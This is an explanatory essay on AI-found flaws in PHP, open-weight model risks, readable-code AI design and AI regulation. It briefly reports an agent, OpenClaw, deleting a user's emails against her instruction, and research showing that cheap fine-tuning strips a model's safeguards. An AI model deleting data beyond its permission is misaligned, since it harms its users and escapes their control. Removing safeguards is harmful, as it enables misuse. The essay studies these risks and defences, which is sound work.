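*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that PHP, an open-source programming language, runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger run commands on a server. In the more serious one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave half-finished data behind, which PHP later treated as valid. On one common type of server, an attacker could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran, so careful programming by the website's owner gave no protection.

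The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the problem back to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs while fixing something else. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair would have either broken existing programs or required changes to many extensions that outsiders maintained. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". PHP's stable interfaces, which had let so many people extend it separately, also made it hard to repair.

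On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, working on an audit that OpenAI had financed, reported a way to exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The foundation's security staff then made the repair their top priority. It took 71 days, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did is only partly right. A person saw the first signs of them, and AI showed how dangerous they were. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) also reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Three days after that attempt, the flaws' official reference numbers began circulating online, and the maintainers published the fixes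 earlier than planned. The network company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and later millions. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

Few of the attacks seem to have worked. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six succeed by 29 October. The most serious known case was a suspected Chinese operation against servers affiliated with the US government. The attackers used PHP to run commands on a firewall, then used a separate flaw in Linux to gain full control. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) counts 25 servers and describes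 the attack code as AI-assisted. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that no WordPress site had been compromised by 30 October, although WordPress is written in PHP. The damage from a single flaw can therefore vary greatly between the assembled systems that contain it.

### Whether many eyes still help

Raymond's maxim that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow has always applied less well to security flaws than to ordinary bugs, because users complain about crashes but seldom notice hidden flaws. AI models make searching for such flaws much cheaper. In July 2026 a researcher used one to find a critical flaw in WordPress and turn it into a working attack. This took about ten hours and roughly $25 of a monthly subscription, according to Securonix's *One missing array element*.

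Attackers can also learn from a published fix by comparing the new code with the old to find the flaw, which models do quickly. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records that attacks on WordPress began within hours of the July fix, and Securonix adds that public attack code appeared before most administrators had updated. Attackers can compare versions of a closed program too, but they must work from the binaries.

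Fast patching therefore matters more than it used to. Someone who updated PHP on the day the fix was released had already been exposed for four days, counting from the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaw. If they had instead taken the 7 or 30 days usually allowed for patching critical flaws, they would have been exposed for 11 or 34 days. Amazon now wants people to measure these deadlines in hours.

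Maintainers are the slower part of the process. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), PHP's security team counts 15 vulnerabilities published between July and mid-October and 106 reports closed because they were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, or about seven closed reports for every published flaw. Dismissing a false report can take as long as confirming a real flaw. The team uses AI to group reports with the same cause, but a person tries to reproduce each one and writes or reviews every repair.

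In the long run AI could still favour defenders. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and if its maintainers search with the best model first, an attacker with a weaker model may find few left. PHP's team had access to restricted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, so 71 days of repair would fit within that lead, but two years of disagreement would not. PHP may also still have many flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the maintainers patched seven more critical flaws in November, including one that the October repair had not fully fixed. PHP also has a foundation and paid staff, whereas xz relied on a single maintainer, Collin.

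### Models that nobody can recall

Website owners want to install the repairs that PHP's maintainers publish, but a criminal using Moonshot's K3 would want to keep the old version if Moonshot published a safer one. A model is also harder to fix than ordinary software, because its makers can seldom trace a fault to particular weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) drew on differences like these to argue that openness had mostly been good for software, but that some future models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first.

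Users can remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used less than $200 of fine-tuning to make the largest Llama 2 chat model comply with most harmful requests. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts relevant to biological weapons, and their models resisted 300 million tokens of later training on that subject. The models could still use such information if somebody put it in the prompt. Hacking is harder to filter out because it relies on ordinary programming skill, which may be why K3.1 Pro did well on AISI's tests even after Moonshot had cut its hacking data.

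The need for chips limits the danger somewhat. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running a large model at scale still requires specialised equipment, mostly in data centres, where governments can intervene. But a single copy is cheap to run. K3's weights would fill twenty chips, which would cost $40 an hour at $2 per chip per hour.

Open weights also have safety benefits that are hard to get otherwise. Researchers can record what happens inside the model, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later. Customers of a closed service can do little of this, and the company may change or withdraw the model at any time. Seger and colleagues suggest giving selected researchers and auditors deeper access to closed models instead. The company can then still recall the model, but it can also limit what outsiders publish, as Anthropic did with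 METR's report.

Selective access also does not address Hibbard's worry about control by a small group. Kryś and colleagues recognise that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. But nobody can switch such a model off, for the same reason that nobody can take it away from its users.

The case for releasing a model's weights depends on how much the model adds to what people can already do. A small model that translates or sorts invoices adds little danger when dozens of others exist. But releasing the first open-weight model that can plan a serious attack on a power grid gives attackers an ability that companies could previously monitor and cut off.

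### Systems made of readable code

Some safety researchers would like to build AI mostly from code that people can read. Language models would write the code in small pieces, and people and automatic tests would check each change, as in an ordinary open-source project. Small neural networks could do jobs such as recognising a shape in a photograph, with readable code combining their results. A reviewer could check whether an accounting assistant built this way contained code for sending money, whereas testers of a large neural network can only report whether it tried to send money during their tests.

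Performance is the main obstacle. Readable code can sometimes perform very well. Stockfish was already far better than any human chess player when people had written all its rules for judging positions. But even Stockfish now uses a neural network, and nobody has written a readable program that converses as well as a language model.

Readable code can also be too long for a person to check. At 200 lines an hour, checking ten million lines would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years. AI models could do most of the checking, but people would then have to trust the models. A skilled author can make malicious code look harmless, and programmers used to compete at this in the Underhanded C Contest. Even well-tested parts that contain no malicious code can fail when combined, as OpenClaw's did when it deleted a user's emails.

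A more modest version of the idea is practical now. Only a written instruction protected the OpenClaw user's inbox. If the harness had contained code that blocked every deletion until she pressed a button, the model could not have deleted her email without her approval, even if it lost the instruction. Reviewers can check a rule like this without understanding the model's weights. It would not stop the model from giving bad advice, and anyone who runs an open harness can delete the rule.

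### Whom the law reaches

Several parties may share responsibility for an assembled system. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats them differently. The table shows how the Act applies to the invoice assistant built around Kimi K3.

| Party | Example | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Moonshot AI | Must document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data |
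| Modifier | Somebody who fine-tunes K3 for accounting | Becomes a model maker only after a very large modification |
| Assembler | The team that sells the assistant | Has heavy duties if the use is high-risk, such as screening job applicants |
| Host | A company that rents out chips | Has no duties just for supplying the chips |

The act exempts makers of open-source models from most of the documentation requirements, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It also exempts many open-source systems altogether, but not those that are high-risk or do something it prohibits. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement, so K3's licence probably doesn't qualify.

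The largest models lose the exemption regardless of licence. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its maker must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The earlier estimate for a model the size of K3.1 Pro, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is just under the limit but leaves out the later rounds of training, which also count. The Commission can order a maker to withdraw a model from the market, but copies already downloaded will still work.

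Most people who modify a model don't take on a model maker's legal duties. Under the guidelines, someone who alters a model legally becomes its maker only if the alteration takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For K3.1 Pro, that would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost 5,000 times less, and removing safeguards can take much less than that. The rule spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork, but a person who makes a model dangerous may also have none of a model maker's duties.

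The assembler is usually the easiest party to find, since it has customers and an address, but it may know little about the model it is responsible for, because makers seldom publish their training data. The EU's AI Act also excuses makers of free tools, other than general-purpose models, from having to give information to assemblers of high-risk systems. An amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

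A separate European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, makes companies that sell digital products responsible for the security of the open-source components inside them. Volunteers who publish code without selling it are exempt, and foundations that support such projects have lighter duties. This puts the cost on businesses that can pay it. If those businesses fund repairs, projects like xz could benefit a great deal.

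### Chinese models and two governments

Many collaged systems depend on Chinese weights, which both the US and Chinese governments may restrict. In a report published on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Mozilla notes that by September the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

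The risk depends on how a company uses the model. If it sends customers' data to a service in China, the operator can read the data. If it runs the weights on its own chips, the data can stay there, which leaves the risk of a hidden flaw in the model that tests might miss. The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years. The harness experiments suggest that a coding agent can switch models quickly, but a company that has fine-tuned a model and built its tests around it would have much more to redo.

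China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The controls would therefore not cover weights that anyone can already download, but developers might need a licence to publish a future model. Meanwhile, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

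Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the proposal, so the proposal did not end such releases. But a community that builds on Chinese models could still lose its next base model if the Chinese government restricts releases, or lose many of its American users if the US government restricts use of the models.

### Rules that count computing power

Rules based on training compute, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, are attractive because compute is easier to measure than danger. Large data centres are also easy to find, and few companies own them. A government that knows where the chips are can ask who is training a large model and, in an emergency, order the run to stop. All of this gets harder if training is spread across many places. Kryś and colleagues warn that someone could divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees how large it is. If a training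 network has no organiser, there might be nobody the government could order to stop it.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* makes the opposing case. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, whether at one site or many. Governments can track those companies' purchases, and cloud companies can share information about their customers. Kryś and colleagues accept much of this. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

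The decentralised training runs so far support the less alarmed view. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold, and each of the large runs had an identifiable organiser. But developers are doing more reinforcement learning, which is easier to decentralise. A scattered group could start from a strong open-weight model and improve a dangerous ability without doing a frontier-sized run.

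Better training methods weaken a fixed compute limit even when all training stays in large data centres. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about 6 × 10²³ in four years, not much more than Covenant-72B used. Regulators could lower the limit each year, but it would then cover many more harmless models. They could also test models' abilities directly, but somebody would have to give them each model before its weights are public.
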